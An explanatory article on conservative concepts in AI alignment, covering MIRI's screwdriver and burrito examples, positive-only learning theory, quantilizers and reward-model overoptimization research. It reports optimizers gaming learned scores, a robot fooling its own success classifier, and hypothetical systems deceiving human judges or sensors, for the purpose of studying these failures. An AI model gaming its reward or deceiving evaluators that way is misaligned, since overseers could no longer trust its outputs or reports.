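# Conservative concepts: learned categories that exclude extreme edge cases when an AI optimizes for them

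## What a conservative concept is and why it was proposed

A conservative concept is a learned category that includes only things similar to the examples it was learned from. An AI system using such a concept to make a screwdriver would make an ordinary one, not a peculiar object that only technically satisfies the learned rule. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, posed the design of such concepts as an open problem in 2015 and 2016. They were thinking of future systems that could build things and carry out plans no person had thought of, and they expected that a category that works well for classifying objects would work badly as a goal for these systems.

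### Sorting items and searching for them

A classifier is a program that estimates whether an item belongs to a category, usually as a probability. It learns from examples that a person has labelled as members (positive examples) or non-members (negative examples). A false positive is a non-member that the classifier accepts.

A reward model returns a score instead of a verdict. In the usual recipe, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, an initial AI model writes two responses to each prompt, human annotators choose the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their choices. The assumed link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, where r is the score:

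P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training fits these differences on the kind of response the initial model wrote, so it doesn't constrain how high a very different response might score.

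An optimizer is any procedure that searches through options for the one with the highest score, and optimization pressure is how hard it searches. An optimizer applied to a classifier or a reward model can find mistakes that testing misses. Suppose a classifier errs on one object in a million. A test on 20,000 objects would most likely reveal no mistakes, but an optimizer that can consider ten billion designs could find about ten thousand. Because it ranks designs by score, those the classifier overrates most rise to the top. Even this estimate is optimistic, since the one-in-a-million rate holds for objects like those in the test, and a design that nobody has ever built may be nothing like them. Reward models have the same problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) sums up several lines of research as showing that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not guarantee good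 behaviour in the system trained on the reward model's scores.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, includes conservative concepts among its eight topics and explains the problem in terms of negative examples. For ordinary classification, the negative examples in the training set only need to resemble those the classifier will encounter later. But when a system searches for whatever the classifier rates most probable, the negative examples that matter are edge cases, and training sets contain few of them. Edge cases are objects that the learned rule accepts or scores highly but that people would reject or find bizarre.

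The agenda took its diagnosis from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of them. The optimizer may still change a variable left out of the objective, because variables compete for the same resources. For example, a factory might be scored on how many of its objects pass a screwdriver classifier. Length isn't part of the score, but shorter screwdrivers need less steel, so the factory can make more of them. The optimizer therefore makes the screwdrivers as short as they can be and still pass the classifier.

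The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control (cited in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives its common wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Conservative concepts are meant to address a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls edge instantiation, in which the option with the top score is a weird extreme of everything possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, his page on the explanatory website Arbital, gives his standard example. An early proposal for making AI safe was to train it on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes to bring about. A powerful optimizer with that target might turn all the matter in reach into microscopic smiley faces,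 since it could make far more of those than of full-sized smiling people. Forbidding this one outcome would probably just lead the optimizer to the next extreme, so the conservative proposal is to narrow the category itself.

### Four numbers and the rules that fit them

Yudkowsky's page introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Many rules fit these answers, and some include more numbers than others.

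| Rule | What it accepts | Members beyond the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 | No limit |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine numbers | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | Seven numbers | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four numbers | None |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, so a learner that favors simplicity would choose it. But it accepts 9^999, which is odd but otherwise has little in common with 3 and 19. The bare list excludes strange cases like this, along with every other new number. The two rules in the middle are the conservative ones. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines a conservative boundary as one that is relatively simple and accepts as few things as possible.

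Those two demands conflict, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh them, such as how much extra complexity to accept in order to exclude 9 and 15. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, doubted that the bare list is really more complex than "all primes between 3 and 19", because a learner would need more numbers before using the definition of a prime became simpler than listing them. The doubt seems right for four small numbers. It weakens as examples grow in number and detail, because a list of thousands of complete physical descriptions is enormous, and almost any pattern in them can be described more briefly.

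### Screwdrivers and burritos

The screwdriver task comes from Taylor and colleagues. Engineers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, in the simplest case as detailed 3D scans, and then tell it to make screwdrivers. They want fairly average ones, but an extremely tiny screwdriver may be cheaper and easier to produce, and may well fit the simplest description of a screwdriver. The smallest possible concept is too narrow because it contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot reproduce any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it can make no screwdrivers.

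The burrito example is a little older. Jessica Taylor's forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, online by July 2015, uses it throughout. The post describes a hypothetical factory that assembles burritos atom by atom from configuration files, and it proposes a numerical measure of how unnatural a burrito is. A comment under the post adds a reason to distrust the narrowest possible concept. An exact copy of a training burrito would satisfy it, but making one takes nanotechnology, which the operators would much prefer the system avoid.

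In Arbital's version, the learner sees five burritos and five non-burritos, and the task is to make a sixth burrito that people can safely eat. None of the five negative examples contains botulinum toxin, so nothing in the examples would lead a learner that picks the simplest rule to add "and not poisonous." The operators could add a burrito with botulinum to the negatives, but the learner might still accept one with ricin, and if they added that too, one with radioactive iodine-131. Yudkowsky hoped that conservatism would exclude poisons by relying on the positive examples instead, since they contain none of them, not even the ones nobody thought to list.

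A reader of that page asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives. Another comment expressed this as a formula that weights false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and adds a penalty for complexity. The answer in the thread was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty is training data that are ambiguous in ways their makers do not know about. The formula does not remove this difficulty. If the training set contains no poisoned burritos, a rule that would accept them produces no false positives in training, so the heavier weight has no effect, and the complexity penalty still favours the broader rule.

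Conservatism can apply to how a system makes something as well as to what it makes. In what Arbital calls conservative planning, a system prefers plans that resemble approved plans or the usual ways such things come about. To make a burrito, it buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could have built a machine to assemble the burrito from molecules. Similarly, an AI inside a video game that has watched human players walk around moves a box across the room along the ground, as the players moved, even though it can design an object that flies. If an unusual step has real advantages, the system could flag it and let a person decide.

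Yudkowsky did not present conservative concepts as a full solution. A conservative version of the smiling-faces goal might require smiles on real humans who feel pleasure, and a conservative planner might then produce those smiles with existing drugs such as heroin. That outcome is closer to what people want than microscopic smiley faces, but it is still horrible. He also saw that a strong optimizer might search the conservative category for the member that is best by some further criterion. It may then find a dangerous one, unless the notion of conservatism is simple enough to have no loopholes.

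### Categories of things, not of pictures

Two burritos can look identical to a camera even if only one is poisonous. A boundary around images of burritos, however tight, would include both. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the boundary drawn around the objects in the world that, according to the system's model, cause its sensor readings.

The mistake is easy to make in practice. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano relayed a story from the robot-learning researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had demonstrated a task (Christiano thought it was putting a block into a slot), trained a robot to recognize success, and then trained it to reach a state it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where the block looked to the robot's cameras as though it were in the slot. Adding information about the robot's joint positions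 fixed the problem.

More sensors will not always be enough. Taylor and colleagues considered a system whose goal is food in a room and whose training signals come from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. A printed photograph of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a successful deception of the person would together produce the same signals as a real sandwich. They sketched a fix that starts from a state of the world G in which there is certainly a sandwich. A function φ reduces each state S to a short list of features, and the system scores S by how close φ(S) is to φ(G). If training selects features that predict future observations well, the state with the photograph should be far from G by this measure, because moving the camera would reveal that the sandwich is only a picture.

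A more capable system could defeat this by plugging itself into a simulated world where every later observation matches a real sandwich. The agenda suggests requiring the features to change slowly over time. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so its features at that moment would be far from G and could not reach G in one step if they had to change slowly. Nobody had formalized or tested this idea, and the screwdriver task avoids the problem only by assuming complete scans.

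### What the available methods lacked

The agenda covers the techniques that a machine-learning engineer would have tried in 2016. The simplest is to train a classifier and then produce the object it accepts with the highest confidence. This leads to edge cases; researchers had already shown that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier confidently wrong. Adversarial training adds such images to the training set with correct labels. But people find it hard to label many strange objects correctly, and even after training on many of them, the neural networks of the time had other weaknesses of the same kind.

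Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is another way to learn what someone intends. Its naive forms would also learn a simple boundary between good and bad cases, and maximizing the learned reward would again lead to extreme edge cases.

Generative adversarial networks look more promising because they aim directly at resemblance. One network makes objects, and a second, the critic, is trained to distinguish them from real examples. The first network improves by making objects that are harder for the critic to distinguish. Taylor and colleagues objected that telling objects apart is often much easier than making them. If the system cannot obtain the exact shades of paint on the training screwdrivers, a good critic will reject everything it makes. With a weak critic, the objects could differ from the examples in ways too subtle for the critic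 to detect, a danger Taylor described in a 2016 talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The method therefore needs a critic that ignores differences in paint but detects poison, and such a critic would already contain most of a conservative concept.

The agenda's own first suggestion was to reduce each example to its important features and to generate new objects that match on those features alone, which would take care of the paint. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an item into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, is one tool for the job. It is also a learned model with edge cases of its own, and it may declare a match for something bizarre. Anomaly detection, the automatic spotting of items unlike the rest of the data, might catch some of these. The recommendation was to build the combination, look for where it breaks, and go on from there. (The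 agenda also mentions, more briefly, accepting only items that are unambiguously positive.)

Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept and whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a class held together by something real, as gold and mammals are. The description "neither the simplest nor the smallest" leaves a vast range of concepts between those two. Human intuitions about which screwdrivers are normal may follow no single principle, in which case each category would need its own treatment. Taylor's talk was clearer about the drawback, which is that a conservative system would wrongly refuse some good sandwiches to avoid accepting toxic or otherwise bizarre ones.

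### Would a good judge make the work unnecessary?

Christiano thought that much of this effort was misdirected. In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal on 19 March 2016, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, but they have nothing to check it against. He felt hopeless about this case. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some judging process would accept given enough time, and people can actually run that process. The only worry then is mistakes, and he saw no need for special work on conservative concepts. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a learner rewarded for satisfying the judge can learn it unaided and make things that are definitely burritos to get the reward.

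Yudkowsky replied that he did not follow. Generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that nobody could tamper with, or fool with a poison unknown to its builders.

Christiano answered that the outcome depends on how strong the judge has to be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought it more likely that the judge needs to be only modestly stronger than the system making the burritos. Because the judge needs to check only about 1% of cases, it could use fifty times the maker's resources on each and still increase the total resources used by only half. It could also inspect the steps of a plan before the maker takes them, and examine the maker's internal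 computation. But he did not think that just asking the judge about the burrito would be enough, because the maker might find a trick that the judge had not considered. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

In another thread, under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Christiano proposed that a system should weigh many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be conservative. If the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, maximizing the probability may mean making a burrito fresher than any normal one. Or the system might learn how people classify burritos and make an object whose appearance leaves them wrongly certain that it is one. He allowed that a rich enough set of hypotheses might solve this by itself.

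Christiano's conclusion follows from his premise, but the premise is demanding. The judge has to be right about the burrito it rates highest, not just about ordinary ones, because that is the burrito the maker will bring it. Today's reward models are weaker than the judge he described, because they learn to approximate human judgement from a limited sample of outputs.

MIRI did not work on its side of the question for long. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it rated its progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and placed most work on the 2016 agenda under "error tolerance" and "value specification". It gave these categories 1 and 2 respectively for 2016, after predicting 3 for each, and forecast 1 for both in 2017. In its later review of 2017, MIRI reported that it had reduced its focus on the agenda and that the researchers working on it had moved to other projects. It still considered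 the problems highly important, but said it had made the change because work on them had so far proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

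## Learning a category that stays close to the examples

A learner can stay close to its examples in two ways. It can draw the tightest boundary around them that the permitted shapes allow, which puts every item either inside or outside. Or it can estimate how often ordinary processes produce each kind of item, and avoid making anything much more often than those processes do. Both approaches have mathematical guarantees that depend on assumptions about what the learner measures or models.

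### The tightest fit

The textbook case comes from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989), in which a learner must work out what "medium build" means for men. It has records of height and weight, each labeled yes or no. Suppose the true category is a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which makes a rectangle on a chart. The learner draws its own rectangle, using the lowest and highest weights and heights among the positive examples as the sides.

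All the positive examples lie inside the true rectangle, so the learned rectangle does too. The learner may wrongly reject a man of 151 pounds because its lightest example weighed 154, but it never wrongly accepts anyone. This holds however the next case arises, so an optimizer could search ten billion combinations of height and weight without finding a false positive.

The price is that the learner refuses some true members, and Blumer and colleagues showed how many examples are enough to keep the price low. With d features, the rectangle has 2d sides. Imagine a strip just inside each side of the true rectangle, wide enough to hold a share ε/2d of the population. If at least one example lands in every strip, the learned rectangle misses at most a share ε. The chance that m random examples all miss a given strip is at most e^(−mε/2d), and there are 2d strips, so the chance of missing any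 of them is at most 2d times that. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ)

For a 95% chance of erring on at most 5% of the population, ε and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives 80 × ln 80, or about 351 examples, for two features and 40,000 × ln 40,000, or about 424,000, for 1,000 features, though the learner may need fewer. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that the tightest-fit rule achieves the best possible error rate up to a constant factor. For rectangles, this means the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features, without the extra logarithm.

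Suppose the items are burritos and the features are weight and length. A burrito full of botulinum toxin can fall in the middle of both ranges, so the rectangle accepts it. The proof is still correct, but its assumption fails because no rectangle over weight and length separates safe burritos from poisoned ones. If toxin concentration is also a feature, its value is zero in every positive example. The rectangle then has no width in that dimension and excludes burritos with even a trace of toxin, although the learner has never seen a poisoned one. Yudkowsky hoped conservatism would exclude poisons in this way, but it works only if someone has measured the toxin or something that varies with it.

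Measuring everything doesn't solve the problem either, because requiring an item to fall within the observed range on every feature can exclude ordinary items. With 100 positive examples, a new ordinary item falls outside the observed range of any one continuous feature with probability 2/101. It passes on two independent features about 96% of the time, but on 1,000 independent features only about twice in a billion. Using the 10,000 screwdrivers in MIRI's task as examples would raise the pass rate on 1,000 features to 82%. Real features are correlated, which also raises the pass rate, but a detailed 3D scan has far more than 1,000 measurements.

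### Accepting only what every rule accepts

The same caution works for categories that aren't rectangles. A learner can keep every hypothesis that fits its data and accept an item only if all of them accept it. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call this the unanimity principle. They had question-answering systems in mind, where "don't know" is a better reply than a wrong number to someone who asks how many painkillers to take. If the true hypothesis is among those the learner keeps, it agrees with every unanimous answer, so those answers must be correct. No rule with the same guarantee can answer more questions, because any guess could be wrong where the hypotheses disagree.

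For rectangles, unanimity and the tightest fit are the same rule. Every rectangle that contains all the positive examples also contains the tightest one, so all of them accept whatever is inside it. The tightest rectangle is itself a candidate, so at least one candidate rejects anything outside it. Negative examples can eliminate some larger candidates, but they never change what the learner accepts. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) makes the same point about every family of rules in which the overlap of any members is also a member.

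Khani and colleagues tested the principle on GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions that a program must translate into formal queries. The data violated some of their assumptions, yet every answer the system gave was correct, and it recovered 59% of the full queries. If a few labels may be wrong, the learner has to be more cautious and keep more hypotheses, so the hypotheses agree on fewer inputs.

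If a tight rectangle and a much larger one both make no mistakes in training, the false-positive penalty proposed on Arbital gives no basis for choosing between them. Under a unanimity rule, the system refuses when they disagree. More data doesn't remove the need for such a rule. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* imagined showing a superhuman engineer millions of good burritos and millions of bad burritos and other objects, then asking for something more like the good ones. The commenter expected disaster, because the examples could not cover most of what such a system could build.

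Conservative concepts are also supposed to be simple, and for some families of rules this conflicts with tightness. For example, a half-plane accepts everything on one side of a straight line, but the region shared by all the half-planes that contain a set of examples is a polygon, not a half-plane. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that are given only positive examples and must choose a rule from the original family. That restriction doesn't change which families are learnable when learners get both positive and negative examples, but it does when they get only positive ones. For some families, the learner then has to pick a rule at random from a list. Only a small fraction of the rules on the list accept any particular wrong item, so the random choice protects well against an item fixed in advance. It protects much less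 against an optimizer that can search for wrongly accepted items after the rule is chosen.

### Making new members from positive examples alone

So far the learner has only judged items. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) examines when it can produce new ones. An adversary picks a "language", which can be any infinite set of strings, from a known list and reveals its members one at a time, in any order. The learner sees no negative examples and gets no feedback. Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) had shown that a learner in this position usually cannot work out which language it is seeing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list, there is still an algorithm that after some finite point produces only new strings that belong to the language.

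Their example of evenly spaced integers shows why generating is easier. Suppose the list holds every such sequence that runs upward forever, some with a lowest member and some without, and the learner has seen 5, 11 and 17. The category could be every sixth number, all the odd numbers or all the integers. The learner can never be sure of the lowest member, because the adversary may still reveal a smaller one. But every sequence on the list that contains the three examples also contains 23, 29 and 35, so by unanimity the learner can safely produce those numbers without knowing which sequence is correct.

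Requiring unanimity can also leave a learner unable to generate anything new. If the list includes, for each string, a language that lacks only that string, no new string belongs to every candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this problem by working from provisional languages that it keeps refining, but it may produce invalid strings early on. The learner can't tell when it has stopped producing them, which is a serious problem if one invalid item could be a poisoned burrito. Validity is also a weaker requirement than normality. In the integer example, a number with a hundred digits is as valid as 23.

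Refining can also leave out much of the true language, since the provisional languages may become ever thinner parts of it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures coverage as the share of the language's first N strings that the algorithm eventually produces, as N grows. For the original algorithm, this share is sometimes zero. A later algorithm guarantees one half for every list, and *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that no higher constant is possible. If the adversary reveals only part of the language, the guarantee falls to half of that part's density, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

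Coverage that is good on average can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, required good coverage in every sufficiently large region, and found that achieving the best possible coverage of one language can require worse coverage of another. Thin coverage is tolerable for a conservative concept, because a factory that makes only one good kind of screwdriver has still done what its operators asked. The density results suggest that a learner can often produce valid outputs while giving up less variety than the 2024 algorithm did, at least if early mistakes are acceptable.

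### Bits of unnaturalness

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor replaced the boundary with a probability distribution. The hypothetical system learns b, the distribution of natural burritos, from atom-by-atom descriptions of real ones, which Taylor assumed it could do with unlimited computing power. If the system draws a description from b and a nanofactory builds it, the result should be about as safe as an ordinary burrito.

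If the factory cannot build every burrito, drawing from b and keeping only the buildable ones can be dangerous. The learning method Taylor had in mind gives every burrito a probability above zero, so if the only buildable burritos contain hostile nanomachines, the factory is guaranteed to make one of them.

Taylor's measure of this danger compares the distribution f that the system actually uses with the natural one. The bits of unnaturalness, k, are the logarithm of the largest ratio between them:

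k = log₂ max f(x)/b(x), taken over all burritos x

If f is b restricted to buildable burritos, then 2^k is one divided by the chance that a natural burrito is buildable. Because k depends on the largest ratio, a system cannot hide one suspicious item among many ordinary ones. It could do so if k measured the average distance from b.

The guarantee takes one line. No burrito is more than 2^k times as likely under f as under b, so if every burrito x has a cost c(x) that is never negative, then

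Σ f(x)·c(x) ≤ 2^k · Σ b(x)·c(x)

Ten bits can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 1,024. Suppose one natural burrito in ten million kills someone. A system limited to ten bits would make at most about one deadly burrito in 9,800, and it would reach that rate only if it favoured deadly burritos as strongly as the limit allows. If the natural rate were one in a thousand, the bound would allow every burrito to be deadly, so the measure is useful only where the natural process is already very safe.

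Quantilizers, which Taylor introduced later in 2015, apply the same bound to actions. A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from a top fraction instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) limits the expected harm to at most ten times that of drawing from γ when choosing from the top 10% (3.3 bits), and at most a hundred times when choosing from the top 1% (6.6 bits). If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% picks a disastrous one at most 1% of the time, however highly its utility function rates disasters. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

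### Where the bound stops helping

The first problem Taylor lists is paralysis. Any new way of making burritos produces burritos that the old ways rarely did. If a new oven leaves a harmless mark found on one in a million natural burritos, every burrito from it has about 20 bits of unnaturalness, the same as a burrito with an equally rare poison, so a strict limit rules out both. Taylor saw no clear solution, since the system would need a way to decide which departures from the natural distribution are safe.

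A commenter suggested judging each burrito by how little information it takes to describe it, given good recipes. Taylor replied that the arrangement of atoms accounts for most of the information in a burrito, so the highest-scoring burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, which is another edge case.

Repetition is a harder problem. The bound covers one draw, and the bits add up over independent draws. A hundred burritos at ten bits each can reach 1,000 bits, and a bound with a factor of 2^1000 is useless. Taylor worried that many burritos together could reveal most of f, and that f could contain a dangerous message even though each burrito looks fairly normal. Taylor tentatively proposed also limiting the unnaturalness of the process that chooses f. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the right policy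 efficiently, but it assumes that costs are independent across decisions. A message spread over a hundred burritos breaks that assumption, because the harm depends on how the burritos combine.

The bound also requires that costs are never negative. Making a burrito may change the course of history for better or worse, and normally the two possibilities roughly cancel. If half of all natural burritos lead to a gain of 100 and half to a loss of 100, the average is zero, but a system allowed one bit of unnaturalness can make only the bad ones, which lowers the average to −100. A commenter on Taylor's post made the same objection to quantilizers, which can do worse than their base distribution by any amount once gains count as well as losses. How much this matters depends on whether a system can foresee such distant effects well enough to select for them.

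Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, questions the natural distribution itself. He imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in the food chain, so all the training burritos are slightly radioactive. By the time the system starts work, the radiation has faded and no normal burrito matches the examples. Some training burritos also contained bits of tin foil, so the system has learned to tolerate metal. It could then fill its burritos with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon-12 and restore the expected share of carbon-14. If the operators respond to the lack of matches by giving the system more options, the nanomachines lower the measured unnaturalness.

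Taylor asked whether nanomachines would themselves make a burrito very unnatural. Armstrong agreed that they would, but said the distribution allowed for some metal and so didn't rule them out, whereas it ruled out every normal burrito. He added that perhaps he should have chosen a better example. Taylor's question does weaken the example, because a distribution that never assigns zero probability doesn't strictly rule out normal burritos either. Which kind of burrito counts as less natural therefore depends on the details, and a ten-bit limit might well exclude both. Even so, when all the examples share an accidental feature, ordinary methods may fail to reproduce it while a powerful optimizer succeeds. A tight rectangle over carbon-14 and metal content would fail in the same way.

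### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

Taylor treated learning a natural distribution as a thought experiment, but programs now routinely do it for pictures of faces. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses faces as an analogy for human values. People had feared that a system learning something as complicated as human values would leave out a crucial part, yet face generators produce convincing faces with nothing important missing.

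Nate Soares of MIRI objected that if you ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look very human. One commenter thought this request was confused and that the natural reading was to use the most probable of the generator's random inputs, which produced a perfectly normal face. Another replied that probability was the wrong test, because someone who wants a really good essay needs the one that scores highest for quality. The most likely essay would be a single word, or one word repeated, much like Taylor's crystalline burritos.

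A defender of Grace's analogy pointed out that image generators already combine a model of realistic pictures with a second component that steers towards a description, and suggested that an AI could plan the same way. The critic agreed that staying near realistic pictures prevents nightmarish ones, but said that this gives up quality for typicality. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would make poor or grotesque faces, however well a classifier steered it. He argued that good plans for the future might be as far from the training data as faces would be for that generator. The defender answered that a planning system could learn to do new things by retraining on its own simulated attempts.

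Others in the thread noted that Grace had not claimed that face classifiers withstand a determined search, and the analogy holds on that narrower reading. That reading also helps with the burrito task, which needs only a typical sample because the goal is an ordinary burrito. It helps less when operators want something better than their examples, because they then have to rely on a learned score to choose the best candidate.

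## What happens when a learned score is optimized

Image classifiers gave researchers early evidence that a search can find errors in a learned category. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. A year later Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced "fooling images", which are unrecognizable to people but which a classifier assigns to a specific category with high confidence.

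The main defence, adversarial training, protects against changes up to a small fixed size. It also makes the results of a search more recognizable. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) searched for images that an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one labelled differently, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When both classifiers were adversarially trained, people often could not recognize the images.

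Even against small changes, the protection is partial. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the most robust model classifies 78.80% of ordinary images correctly, and 62.12% when the attacker may shift values by half as much. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91% on unaltered ImageNet images, so robustness also comes with lower accuracy. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress. They may also be too high, since a stronger attack reduced one model's accuracy under attack on the 100-category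 version of CIFAR from 44.78% to 42.25%.

Adversarial training gives a classifier no direct guidance on images more than a few colour steps from a real photograph, but a search for edge cases can go beyond that range. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on such images. They took the classifiers two at a time and gave each a different target category, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then looked for a single image that each classifier would confidently place in its own target category. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so every resulting image contained something object-like. Sixty people chose between the two categories for 1,008 of these images in all.

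The majority choice of other viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because whatever a person chooses agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. Individual classifiers could still have scored differently. One that judged as people do would have scored about 86%, and the others would have averaged below 50%.

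Another 17 robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted, provide a better measure of the general gap between classifiers and people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were not detectably closer to human judgement. Using an image generator, as in the debate over Grace's face analogy, kept the pictures object-like but did not make the classifiers right about them.

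### Measuring how far a language model has moved

With language models, researchers can vary the optimization pressure smoothly. In best-of-N, the model writes N responses and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training updates make high-scoring responses more likely. Either way, the usual measure of how far the outputs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the reference distribution, meaning the initial model's responses, and π is the distribution after optimization, then

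KL = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), taken over all responses y

The KL divergence between the optimized and original distributions of responses is zero if they are identical. For best-of-N sampling, it is approximately ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for a thousand responses and 10 for sixty thousand.

KL is an average, so rare outputs affect it much less than they affect Taylor's bits of unnaturalness. Suppose one output becomes a million times as likely as before and now makes up one response in a thousand, while the rest are distributed as before. This change has about 20 bits of unnaturalness, but its KL is only about 0.01 nats.

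Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true value as KL grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The researchers then optimized against a small model and checked the results with the gold one. With d for the square root of KL and R for the gain in gold score over the initial model, two formulas fitted the results:

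Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, even as the learned score keeps climbing. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the selected responses are worse than the initial model's. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

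Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If the learned score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, a search would pick some responses because their noise happened to be high, but higher-scoring responses would still be better on average. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves fell more slowly.

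A common safeguard is to subtract a multiple of KL from the reward, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also reached a much higher KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

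### What later experiments changed

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true value. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The same pattern appears when the score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

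Updating the reward model during training may only delay over-optimization. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only from an expert's numerical scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps after every update. One that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more resistant to over-optimization.

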